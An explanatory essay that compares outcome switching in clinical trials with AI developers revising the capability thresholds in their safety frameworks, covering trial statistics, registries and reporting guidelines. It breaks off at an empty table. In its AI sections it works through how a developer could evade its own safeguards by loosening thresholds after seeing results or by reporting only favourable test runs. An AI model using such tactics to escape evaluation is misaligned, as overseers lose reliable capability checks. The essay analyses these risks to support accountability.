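# Outcome Switching and Protocol Amendments in Clinical Trials as a Precedent for Changing AI Capability Thresholds

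## Trial outcomes, capability thresholds and the comparison between them

Clinical trials are experiments that test medical treatments on people. The company that hopes to sell a drug usually designs and pays for its trial, and can change what the trial measures after it has begun. Outcome switching means reporting different measures from those set before the trial began, without disclosing the change, and medicine has spent decades trying to prevent it. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a version of the same problem, because they too can change the tests they have to meet. Since 2023 several of them have published documents that name levels of dangerous ability in an AI model, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems, at which the company will add protections or stop work. Each company tests its own models against its document and decides when to revise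 it.

### How a randomised trial runs

A randomised trial compares a treatment with an alternative, often a placebo (a dummy pill), by assigning participants to one or the other at random. With enough participants, the groups are similar in age, severity of illness and everything else that might affect the result, so a clear difference between them at the end of the trial was probably caused by the treatment.

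Before a clinical trial begins, its sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) and the doctors who will run it write a protocol. The protocol sets out who may take part, what dose they get and for how long, what the staff will measure, and how the statisticians will analyse it. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, then checks whether the risks to participants are acceptable and whether the consent form tells people what they need to know. For a new drug, the sponsor also needs clearance from the national regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The sponsor enters the plan in a registry, a public, time-stamped database in which later changes stay visible.

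Enrolment can take months or years. A computer assigns each consenting participant to a group, and in a double-blind trial neither the participants nor their doctors know which group that is. Blinding keeps people's hopes from influencing the measurements. It also protects changes to the plan from bias, because people who have not seen results broken down by treatment group cannot choose a measure based on how well the drug performed on it. A sponsor that wants to change an approved protocol writes an amendment (called a modification in EU and UK law) and, if the change is substantial, normally waits for new approval.

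After the last visit, the staff clean up the data and lock the database. In the next step, called unblinding, the statisticians receive the list that links each participant to a treatment, and the sponsor sees for the first time how the groups compare. In many large trials, an independent monitoring committee has already reviewed interim results in confidence so that it could recommend stopping the trial if it was harming people. If the sponsor wants to sell the drug, it sends the regulator a far longer file than any journal would print. It usually also submits a paper to a medical journal, whose editors and outside reviewers decide whether to publish it. Doctors who hear of the trial mostly do so through that paper.

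### Outcomes and outcome switching

An outcome, or endpoint, is what a trial measures to judge a treatment. Most trials have many, and the protocol lists one or a few as primary, meaning that the trial is judged mainly on those.

In a hypothetical trial of a drug for high blood pressure, the sponsor enrols 600 people and gives half of them the drug and half a placebo. The protocol names as primary outcome the average change in systolic pressure (the upper number in a reading) from the start to week 12, though staff take readings at every visit. At unblinding, pressure at week 12 has fallen by 9 points in the drug group and by 8 in the placebo group, a gap that chance could easily produce. At week 6 the gap was 4 points, which chance would rarely produce in a trial of this size. The sponsor publishes a paper that gives the change at week 6 as the primary outcome and doesn't mention the switch.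 The numbers in the paper are all true, but a reader who hasn't looked up the registry entry will think the drug succeeded on the outcome chosen in advance. In fact it failed on that outcome, and the sponsor chose week 6 from among several measures after seeing the results. Even a useless drug will do well on some measures if there are enough to choose from.

Moving the time of measurement is one form of switching. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), an audit of trials in five leading medical journals, lists the other common forms. The sponsor of the blood-pressure drug could have dropped the week-12 result from the paper, demoted it to a secondary outcome, or added an unplanned measure, such as the share of patients whose pressure fell by at least 10 points.

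There are often valid reasons to change an outcome after a trial starts, so Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change. Their audit took this standard from CONSORT, guidelines for reporting trials that hundreds of journals endorse. CONSORT requires papers to report the outcomes set in advance, fully defined, and any changes made to them after the trial starts, with reasons.

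### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

The AI counterpart starts with a conditional promise. A primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives its form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the protections are not ready in time, the developer delays release or further development until they are. The primer presents this as a compromise that people with opposite forecasts could accept, because it requires protections soon if dangerous models arrive soon, and little more than some testing if they never do.

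A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has said that stronger safeguards or other action are required. A safety framework is the document in which the developer states its thresholds and what follows when a model reaches them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, that version tied levels of capability to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic has since changed the policy substantially. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks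 and provisions for updating the document in all twelve.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of the three areas it tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself). A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

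No single test directly measures a threshold worded like that, so developers assess it in steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes three common methods, which differ in the effort they require and the strength of the evidence they provide. The least demanding is to compare the new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe enough. If the new model is stronger, testers can check whether it removes a particular obstacle that experts think holds attackers back, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The most demanding method simulates a large part of an attack. To test for help with biological weapons, for instance, evaluators might have novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed.

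OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would also try to get as much as possible out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask experts to study it further. The group weighs all the evidence, so a score above the indicative threshold does not by itself determine its finding. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

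The capability threshold a model reaches determines what OpenAI must do. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

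OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a post of August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model named Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further tests the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. On September 1 OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company judged those protections sufficient and released the model two days later.

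### The proposed mapping

The comparison between the two fields pairs four things.

| In a clinical trial | At an AI developer | What the pair has in common |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Safety framework | A document written in advance that fixes how the judging will go |
| Outcome | Capability threshold | The thing that the testers are supposed to look at |
| Sponsor | Developer | The party that runs the test and has money at stake in the answer |
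| Trial result | Evaluation result | The finding that may turn out to be unwelcome |

The two fields already share some vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers "prespecify" the capabilities they will test for. In clinical trials, pre-specification means setting a measure, cut-off or analysis before knowing the results it will be applied to.

Trial outcomes and capability thresholds match less closely than the other parts of the comparison. A nurse can read an outcome such as "change in systolic pressure at week 12" off a machine. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a description in words, and tests and indicative scores are used to measure whether a model has reached it. A developer can therefore move the threshold either by rewriting the description or by keeping the wording and changing the tests or scores, which outsiders would find much harder to notice.

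Drug trials and AI tests also differ in which result is unwelcome. A drug's sponsor is normally disappointed when a trial finds no effect, whereas an AI developer has reason to be disappointed when tests find a dangerous ability, because that brings costs and delay. The change to watch for in AI is therefore a loosening, meaning a revision after which a model of given ability triggers fewer or weaker requirements than before. The table has no row for the ethics committee or the regulator, and the people nearest to those roles at OpenAI work for the company or sit on its board. The following sections examine how well the comparison holds.

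### Three kinds of change

Arguments about changing a standard after it was set often fail to distinguish three kinds of change that call for different responses: one disclosed with reasons, one made silently, and one disclosed but made because the result was unwelcome.

An open change with stated reasons is ordinary and often an improvement. Suppose that halfway through enrolment in the blood-pressure trial, other researchers show that 24-hour readings predict strokes better than clinic readings. The sponsor, which has seen no results by group, amends the protocol to make the 24-hour average the primary outcome, updates the registry and explains the change in the paper, so nobody is misled. Goldacre and colleagues also made open changes in their own audit. At the end of the study, they added and declared two outcomes that were not in their protocol, one of them to make their figures comparable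 with an earlier review. They already had their data by then, so readers have to judge the stated reasons, which they can do because the changes were declared.

In a parallel case, OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had entered the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently and reported both the swap and the reason. Companies can be just as open about changes to a whole framework. Google DeepMind (2025) disclosed in a dated addition to its announcement that it was adding a new kind of capability level to its framework from April 17, 2026. OpenAI has also stated in advance that it may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, judges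 that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

The paper that reported week 6 in place of week 12 is an example of a silent change. A developer would make one if it reworded a threshold on its website without marking the edit, or if it dropped a test that the model was about to fail and published only the scores on a replacement test. An earlier dated copy exposes a silent change, and registries supply one for trials. Some developers keep their own record. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog that lists dated versions back to September 19, 2023.

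An open change made because the result was unwelcome is harder to deal with, since it can satisfy every disclosure rule and still mislead. For example, a sponsor could see the week-12 figures, amend the protocol to make week 6 primary, and report in the paper both the change and a respectable reason for it, perhaps that many patients had stopped taking their pills by week 12. Goldacre and colleagues would have counted this as correct reporting, because they did not judge whether the reasons given for a change were valid. That is sensible in an audit, since it is much easier to check whether a paper declares a change than to check the motive behind it. But it means that an audit of undeclared changes will miss changes of this sort altogether.

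In AI, this third act may matter most, and it is also the easiest to allege unfairly. A developer whose model has just crossed a threshold could announce that the threshold was set wrongly, and the developer could be right. Companies write thresholds for abilities that no model yet has, and a model that comes close may give them their first real chance to find out that the wording was poor. To tell a correction from an excuse, an outsider needs to know when the company decided on the change and what results its staff had seen by then. It would also help to know whether the company would have made the same change if the model had stayed below the threshold, but outsiders can usually only guess.

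Dates alone cannot show whether a test result prompted a change to a capability threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the document, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. That timing is equally consistent with a revision planned long before and one prompted by the result.

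## Why changing a measure after seeing results misleads

### Significance tests and false positives

Even a useless drug almost never gives exactly the same average result as a placebo, because the two groups contain different people. Statisticians therefore calculate how often a gap at least as large as the one in the trial would occur by chance if the treatment had no effect on the outcome. The assumption of no effect is called the null hypothesis, and the calculated probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 5% or less.

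The blood-pressure trial from the previous section had 300 patients in each group. If individual patients' changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, about two thirds of them were within 20 points of the average. A useless drug would then produce a gap of at least 1 point between the groups, in either direction, in about 54% of such trials, and a gap of at least 4 points in about 1.4%. So the 1-point gap at week 12 was far from significant, while the 4-point gap at week 6 was well within the 5% limit.

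A false positive, or type I error, is a significant result for a treatment that has no effect. If researchers tested 1,000 useless drugs at the usual 5% threshold, each on one outcome fixed in advance, about 50 would show a significant result, half in the drug's favour and half against it. The 5% is the error rate of the whole procedure, including whatever the researchers would have done if the results had been different, which a reader can't learn from the published figures.

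### How extra outcomes raise the error rate

Suppose that a trial of a useless drug measures k outcomes, and that they are independent, so that a fluke on one makes a fluke on another neither more nor less likely. Each outcome has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. The chance that all k of them show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, and in every other case there is at least one false positive:

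chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

With two independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is just under 10%; *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* gives 0.098. The chance rises to about 23% with five outcomes and 40% with ten, and with fourteen or more, a false positive is more likely than not. A sponsor that picks its primary outcome after seeing the results faces these rates, whatever p-value it reports. If the sponsor of the blood-pressure drug had ten independent measures to choose from, the chance that at least one would look as strong as the week-6 result was about 13%, not 1.4%.

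Regulators often quote lower numbers because they worry mainly about useless drugs that appear to work. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document from the US drug regulator, counts only false findings of benefit. Each outcome has a 2.5% chance of producing one, so the chance of at least one is about 7% for three independent outcomes and 22% for ten.

Outcomes in real trials are rarely independent. A patient whose blood pressure is low at week 6 will probably have low blood pressure at week 12 too, so false positives tend to occur together. If ten outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one outcome, and the chance of at least one false positive would be back at 5%. Partial correlation lowers that chance less than one might expect. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of test results, it is still about 29%, and with a correlation of 0.8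 it is about 17%.

Researchers who want to test several outcomes can correct for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of outcomes, so each of ten outcomes would need a p-value of 0.5% or less. It is stricter than necessary when the outcomes are highly correlated, as *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* notes. The bigger problem is that readers can apply it only if they know how many outcomes there were. *Some Economics of Clinical Trials* (Ottaviani, 2024) quotes the French mathematician Cournot, who wrote in 1843 that someone who hears a result, but not how many attempts came before it, cannot judge the odds that it is a fluke.

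A protocol that seems to name a single outcome can still allow many attempts. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, gives the example of a 24-week trial whose protocol lists "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells in the blood. That could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, whether the count doubled, or whether it rose by at least 50 cells. A sponsor that left the choice open would have four chances of success without departing from its protocol.

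If sponsors switch outcomes after seeing results, results should bunch just past the 5% significance line in trials that changed their outcomes. Ottaviani and two colleagues reported early signs of this in work still in progress. They used a language model to compare the first and last registry descriptions of the primary outcomes in 4,810 drug trials. The number of results jumped at the significance line in trials the model flagged for a major change, but not in the others. The model classified only about four trials in five correctly, but random errors would tend to hide a difference between the two groups, so they are unlikely to explain it.

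### Why a change made blind leaves the error rate alone

Imagine 1,000 sponsors, each testing a useless drug, who all move their primary outcome from week 12 to week 6 before anyone has seen results by group. About 50 of them will get a false positive at week 6, just as about 50 would have got one at week 12. Now imagine that they all look first, and switch only if week 12 has failed and week 6 has succeeded. About 50 still report a false positive at week 12. If the two outcomes are independent, another 47 or 48 report one at week 6, and the error rate has nearly doubled. (Correlation between the two readings would make the increase smaller.)

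A paper from one of those 48 could match, word for word, a paper from a sponsor that switched blind. What separates them is what each sponsor would have done with different results. In general, the false-positive rate is the sum, over all the outcomes a sponsor might choose, of

(chance of choosing that outcome) × (chance that it is significant, given that the sponsor chose it)

Suppose a treatment has no effect and each outcome is tested at the 5% significance level. If the sponsor chooses an outcome without regard to the results by group, that outcome has a 5% chance of being significant, however odd the choice. If the sponsor picks an outcome because it came out significant, the chance is 100%.

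Blinded researchers may still know a great deal, since they can often see every patient's readings and lack only the labels showing who took the drug. *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind* (Posch and Proschan, 2012) shows that a change based on such pooled data need not raise the error rate either, provided that the analysts use a permutation test. For example, a trial that randomly assigns four of its eight patients to the drug can divide them in 70 equally likely ways. If the drug does nothing, every patient would have had the same reading under any of the 70. The analyst calculates the gap between the groups for each possible division, ranks the gaps, and declares significance if the real division is among the top three. Chance alone will put it there 3 times in 70, or 4.3% of the time. Switching to another outcome produces a new ranking, but the unlabelled readings contain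 no hint of which division was the real one, so its chance of landing in the top three is still 3 in 70. In large trials the usual tests give almost the same answers as a permutation test, so the argument applies to those tests too.

Posch and Proschan give an example that is close to a threshold change. In an imagined diet trial, investigators count the people whose systolic pressure rose by 10 points or more. The pooled data show too few such people for any comparison between diets to reach significance, so the investigators lower the cut-off to 5 points. Although they make this change after looking at the data, the false-positive rate stays the same because the data did not show which diet each person was on.

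The protection has limits. A significant result after such a change shows only that the treatment affected at least one of the outcomes the investigators examined, which may not be the new one. The estimated effect size can also be biased, and there is no general way to correct it because nobody specified in advance which changes the investigators might make. Posch and Proschan would therefore allow unplanned changes only when they are really needed.

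Changing a measure is less likely to mislead if the change is planned in advance. Bofill Roig, Gómez Melis and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints*, simulated trials that chose between two candidate primary outcomes by a fixed rule applied to blinded data, and the error rate stayed at its intended level. Adjusting a trial according to the drug's apparent effect is far riskier. According to ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international body of regulators and drug companies, choosing the number of patients in this way can more than double the error rate if the analysis ignores the adjustment.

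### When a change is independent of the data

Evans suggests three questions for judging whether a change was independent of a trial's own results: where the new information came from, whether anyone had reviewed interim data, and who made the decision. He gives the most weight to the last, because the people who decide should not know the results. This may rule out the sponsor, the trial's doctors and, if it has seen interim data, the monitoring committee. Evans would then bring in an outside panel that has not seen the data.

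Occasionally, a trial is under way but nobody can know any results yet. Evans describes a trial of two cholesterol-lowering regimens after bypass surgery whose investigators deliberately started without a primary outcome. They planned to compare X-ray images of the arteries taken at entry and five years later, so they had no results to see for the first five years and used that time to settle the outcome and the analysis. Evans doesn't recommend this as a general practice, but the choice was independent of the data.

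Most trials produce data from the first months, and people can learn more from some of it than they are supposed to know. One example is the pooled event rate, which in a trial with equal groups is the average of the two groups' rates. Suppose earlier studies found that 20% of untreated patients have a heart attack, and the pooled rate in a new trial is 15%. If the untreated patients in the new trial resemble those in the earlier studies, the rate among treated patients must be about 10%, and the sponsor has an estimate of the drug's effect without unblinding anyone. But the patients may instead be healthier than expected, with a rate of 15% in both groups. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* recounts a carvedilol trial, CAPRICORN, that ran into this ambiguity. Its monitoring committee saw that fewer patients were dying than planned for, and the steering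 committee then added a broader outcome, deaths or admissions to hospital for heart problems. To keep the total chance of a false positive within 5%, it allotted 4.5% to the new outcome and 0.5% to the old one.

A sponsor that sees only pooled rates, with the treatment and control groups combined, can still guess how well the drug is working. If the drug has no effect at all, switching outcomes based on that guess cannot raise the false positive rate, because the pooled rates contain no information about which patients were in which group. But guessing does let a sponsor drop an outcome on which the drug seems to be failing and still truthfully say that it was blind.

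Side effects are a more serious problem because they can reveal which treatment an individual patient is receiving. If the blood-pressure drug makes ankles swell, a doctor can guess who is taking it and form an impression of how those patients are doing. Posch and Proschan describe an extreme case in which an investigator measures the level of the drug in each patient's blood but still calls the analysis blinded. That investigator knows who is taking the drug and can choose whichever remaining outcome favours it. With enough outcomes to choose from, the error rate climbs back towards 1 − 0.95^k. Missing data and missed doses can also reveal which group is which if they are more common in one group.

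Evans, by contrast, treats the results of other trials as a credible reason for a change, and on their own they contain no information about the flukes in the trial at hand. Combined with pooled data, they can leak that information, as in the heart-attack example, where the earlier studies supplied the figure needed to work out the other. A change prompted entirely from outside can also cause trouble if researchers have been checking the old outcome during the trial and would have stopped early for a good result. Such a trial tends to stop when the old outcome looks unusually good, and a correlated new outcome will tend to look good then too. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, which grew out of a COVID-19 trial of the drug remdesivir. When the outcome changed after the trial had ended and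 the analysts made no correction, the false-positive rate rose from the intended 2.5% to about 4.2%. A corrected test brought it back to roughly 2.5%.

The practical effect of a change depends on how much information about the results has leaked to the people making it. The most common blinded change is to the number of patients, and *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* describes its effect on the error rate as usually, but not always, negligible in a reasonably large trial.

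### The same test applied to a capability threshold

Tests of AI models are noisy as well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the measured harm rate depends on how testers draw out the behaviour, how they score it and how they sample, so the rate can change while the model stays the same.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on a test of hacking skill. A new model's true score, meaning its average over endless repeats of the test, is 52. Scores from single runs follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is 0.4 standard deviations below the true score, so a single run triggers the safeguards about 66% of the time. If the developer raises the threshold to 55, which is 0.6 standard deviations above the true score, a single run triggers them about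 27% of the time.

The 27% is the same whether the developer raises the line to 55 before the test or only after seeing a score of at least 50, because either way the safeguards trigger at a score of 55 or more. In the trial, waiting nearly doubled the error rate because the second outcome gave the sponsor a second chance of a fluke. Here the developer has one score, and so one chance of a fluke, and changes only the number it compares that score with.

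The important question is therefore whether 55 is the right threshold. If a model with a true score of 52 can help a novice do serious damage, raising the threshold cuts the chance of protection from 66% to 27%, and announcing the change with full reasons doesn't restore it. If such a model is harmless, the old threshold imposed burdens for no benefit, and correcting it is as sound after the test as before it. A badly timed change in a trial leads readers to believe something about the drug that the evidence doesn't support, whereas a threshold is a rule for action, so changing it does good or harm mainly through the new level.

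The trial arithmetic does apply if the developer keeps the threshold fixed and varies the test. A developer that ran the test five times and counted only the lowest score would trigger its safeguards only if all five runs reached 50, which happens about 12% of the time. Varying the test is easy and can change the result a great deal. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran one psychological experiment on language models in 2,430 versions that differed in the model, the prompt, the handling of outliers and other details. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing which version to report.

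Timing also matters for the threshold itself if nothing limits how far the developer may move it. If the developer sets the threshold just above each model's score after seeing it, no model will ever trigger the safeguards.

| Model's true score | Line at 50 | Line at 55 | Line set just above whatever score appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| 52 | 66% | 27% | 0% |
| 60 | 98% | 84% | 0% |

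*Chance that one run of the test triggers the safeguards.*

Under either fixed line, a more capable model is more likely to trigger the safeguards, which is the purpose of a threshold. In the last column, the model's ability has no effect on whether the safeguards trigger.

A limited freedom to revise a threshold is much less damaging, because outsiders can allow for it. If a developer may raise its published threshold of 50 once, by at most 5 points, a cautious outsider can treat it as 55 and ask whether that is safe enough. If the developer may raise it without limit, outsiders can't count on the safeguards at any capability level, even if the developer fully intends to keep its promise and never raises the threshold.

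## Trial registration and the duty to report changes

Readers can allow for a changed outcome only if they can find out what the original was. For this reason, medical researchers publicly register a trial's planned outcomes before the first patient joins, and reporting guidelines ask them to declare any later changes in the finished paper.

### Registration as a condition of publication

The strongest early pressure to register trials came from journal editors. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group that included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if it had been registered before the first patient enrolled. The committee's *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) confirmed that the rule would cover trials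 that started recruiting on or after July 1, 2005. The rule exempted phase 1 trials, which look mainly for toxic effects or study how the body handles a drug. The committee later adopted a broader definition of a trial, which its journals applied from July 2008.

A trial counted as registered only if its entry included all 20 items of a minimum data set that advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) had drawn up. The items include the sponsor, the condition, the treatment, the planned number of participants and the primary outcome. The outcome field must state when the outcome is measured, as in "blood pressure at 12 months". The editors would not accept entries with blank or meaningless fields, because some companies had been typing phrases such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name.

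The data set has since grown to 24 items. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing protocols, reproduces an entry for a New Zealand trial of capsules containing gut bacteria. The sponsor registered the trial on February 14, 2024, about two weeks before enrolment was due to start. The entry lists the primary outcome as the rate of sustained cure of a bowel infection 12 weeks after treatment begins, compared with an antibiotic, and defines "sustained cure". If a paper on this trial reported cures at week 8 instead, anyone could find the change by checking the entry.

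ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, the current version of the rule, requires researchers to register a trial by the time the first patient consents to take part. Registering when they submit the paper would serve none of the rule's purposes, because by then they know the results and can register whichever outcome came out best.

### The US law and its 2017 rule

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a legal duty for many trials, and a federal rule, 42 CFR Part 11, has supplied the details since January 2017. They cover most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices, apart from phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. The sponsor or lead investigator must enter the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. This deadline is later than the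 one the journals set.

The law is stricter about results. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials Registration* explains that the journals require registration but not the posting of results. The Act requires sponsors to post summary results for many trials. The usual deadline is one year after the primary completion date, when staff examine the last participant for the primary outcome, though sponsors can get more time if the FDA has not yet approved the product. They must post results for all the registered primary and secondary outcomes, so a sponsor that leaves a disappointing outcome out of its paper still has to publish the figures on the registry.

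The law also allows registration details for a trial of an unapproved device to stay out of public view, in what officials call a "lock box". ICMJE does not accept a hidden entry as registration, so researchers who want to publish in its journals must opt out of the lock box.

### What a registry history shows

When a sponsor edits an entry, ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions and the date of each change. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2014) describes a multiple sclerosis trial whose primary outcome changed from a disability score taken every 12 weeks to the number of relapses per year. A drug could succeed on one and fail on the other. Someone who saw only the current entry would not know that the primary outcome had changed.

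The blood-pressure trial from the previous sections can show how to read such a history. Suppose that its record contains these dates:

| Date | Event | Primary outcome in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| March 4, 2024 | Sponsor registers the trial | Change in systolic pressure at week 12 |
| April 2, 2024 | First patient enrols | Week 12 |
| September 30, 2025 | Staff take the last week-12 reading | Week 12 |
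| November 18, 2025 | Sponsor edits the entry | Change in systolic pressure at week 6 |

An outsider can see that the sponsor committed to week 12 before anyone enrolled and edited the field seven weeks after the last reading. If the paper presents week 6 as the original plan, the history shows that this is false. But the outsider has to open the version from before enrollment, because the current entry would match the paper. Goldacre and colleagues therefore searched for the last set of outcomes dated before each trial began, using the registry's archive when they could not find a suitable protocol.

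The history does not record why the sponsor made the edit or what it knew at the time. The sponsor may have unblinded the trial in October, seen that the week 12 outcome failed, and looked for a more favorable one. Or its steering committee may have chosen week 6 in the spring, without any results by group, and the staff may have been slow to update the registry. The federal rule generally requires updates only once a year, so a delay of several months is not necessarily suspicious. An edit made before the last reading does not prove good faith, because the doctors may already have inferred from side effects who was taking the drug.

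Counting edits to registry entries can also mislead. Ramagopalan and colleagues downloaded every treatment trial on ClinicalTrials.gov in October 2012 and found that, of those with a registered primary outcome, 31.7% had edited it. But when they read the entries for multiple sclerosis and diabetes trials, they found clearly different outcomes in only 11.9% and 8.7%, respectively. Many of the other edits presumably changed the wording or added detail. The outcome field did not exist until late 2004 and was optional until December 2012, so some early entries probably lacked detail. Industry-funded trials were more likely to have an edited outcome, perhaps because companies switch outcomes more often or because they keep their entries more up to date.

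Some start dates in trial registries are also unreliable, because researchers who register late sometimes change them to make registration appear to have come first, according to Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*. Blanco and colleagues therefore took enrolment dates from the submitted manuscripts.

### Declaring changes under CONSORT

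Papers are supposed to give reasons for any changes to a trial's outcomes. CONSORT, the reporting guideline that Goldacre and colleagues used as their standard, is a checklist of what a paper on a randomised trial should contain. In *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) split the item on outcomes in two. Item 6a asks papers to define in full each primary and secondary outcome set in advance, with the method and timing of its measurement. Item 6b asks for "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". They added 6b because studies had shown that authors often reported outcomes that were not in their protocols and omitted planned ones.

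Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, replaced that version and renumbered the items. Item 14 now covers the planned outcomes and asks for four details of each:

- the variable, such as systolic blood pressure
- the form in which the analysis uses it, such as the change from the start of the trial or the final value
- how the researchers combine patients' figures, for example as a median or a proportion
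- the time point

This closes the gap in Evans's example of a protocol that listed only "CD4 count".

Item 10 now covers changes. Authors should report important changes made after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes and analyses, and give the reasons. The mention of analyses is new and valuable, because researchers can keep an outcome and still alter the result by, say, excluding patients who missed doses. Authors should also distinguish planned additional analyses from those they thought of later, under items 21d and 28. The word "important" leaves some room for argument, since the 2010 item covered any change to an outcome. An author might consider a dropped secondary outcome too minor to declare, but would still have to list it under item 14 and give its result under item 26.

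*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the checklist's companion document, calls for reporting when a change happened, which the checklist itself does not. It describes changing an outcome on the basis of unblinded data as "much more problematic", though it acknowledges that some trials plan for this in advance. Its example of a well-reported change is from an eczema trial that had planned to recruit 200 people. New evidence suggested that patients would notice a smaller improvement than the researchers had assumed, so the researchers lowered the difference they were looking for from 3 points to 2.5 and raised the recruitment target to 303. Readers can judge that reason, and the evidence behind it came from outside the trial.

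CONSORT permits all such changes if authors declare them and give reasons. Schulz and colleagues wrote that the items "do not contain any judgments" on what authors should have done. The sponsor of the blood-pressure drug could switch to week 6 after unblinding and still satisfy item 10 by reporting the switch and a reason in its paper. A careful reader would then give the result little weight. A ban on changes would prevent that paper, but it would also prevent the eczema researchers from correcting their trial. A rule that allowed only good reasons would need somebody to decide which reasons were good, which a checklist cannot do.

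Schulz and colleagues expected disclosure to improve conduct indirectly, because researchers who know they will have to describe a weak trial have a reason to run a better one. They also warned that authors might write whatever the checklist seems to require instead of what they did. To catch this, they wanted reviewers and editors to compare papers with protocols, registry entries and regulators' websites. Declaring changes and registering outcomes therefore depend on each other. Reviewers can use the registry to find changes that a paper conceals, and authors have to explain their changes in the paper.

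### Keeping a record of changes under SPIRIT

SPIRIT is the companion guideline for protocols, so it applies while a trial is still being planned. The current version, *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), says a protocol should include the same four details of every outcome as those listed in CONSORT (item 16), a date and an identifier for each version (item 2), and a plan to communicate important changes to those who need to know (item 31). *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* adds that each new version should list what has changed since the last one, and why. It also says that the protocol should name who has the authority to make amendments, and that an independent body such as the ethics committee should review the substantial ones.

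One of its examples is a surgical trial whose sixth protocol version, dated March 27, 2022, replaced one from September 2020. The researchers had planned to measure how long patients spent on a ventilator as a secondary outcome. They changed this to the share of patients who needed a ventilator for more than seven days after surgery, and explained that hospitals already recorded that complication reliably. This document includes the old outcome, the new one, the date and the reason, whereas a registry history would normally lack the reason.

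But the record helps outsiders only if they can read it. Under both CONSORT and SPIRIT, researchers should state where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, which describes in more detail how they will analyse the data. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends publishing the version that the trial's steering committee signed before the first patient joined, with every later change and its date.

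### Who enforces the rules

| Rule | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
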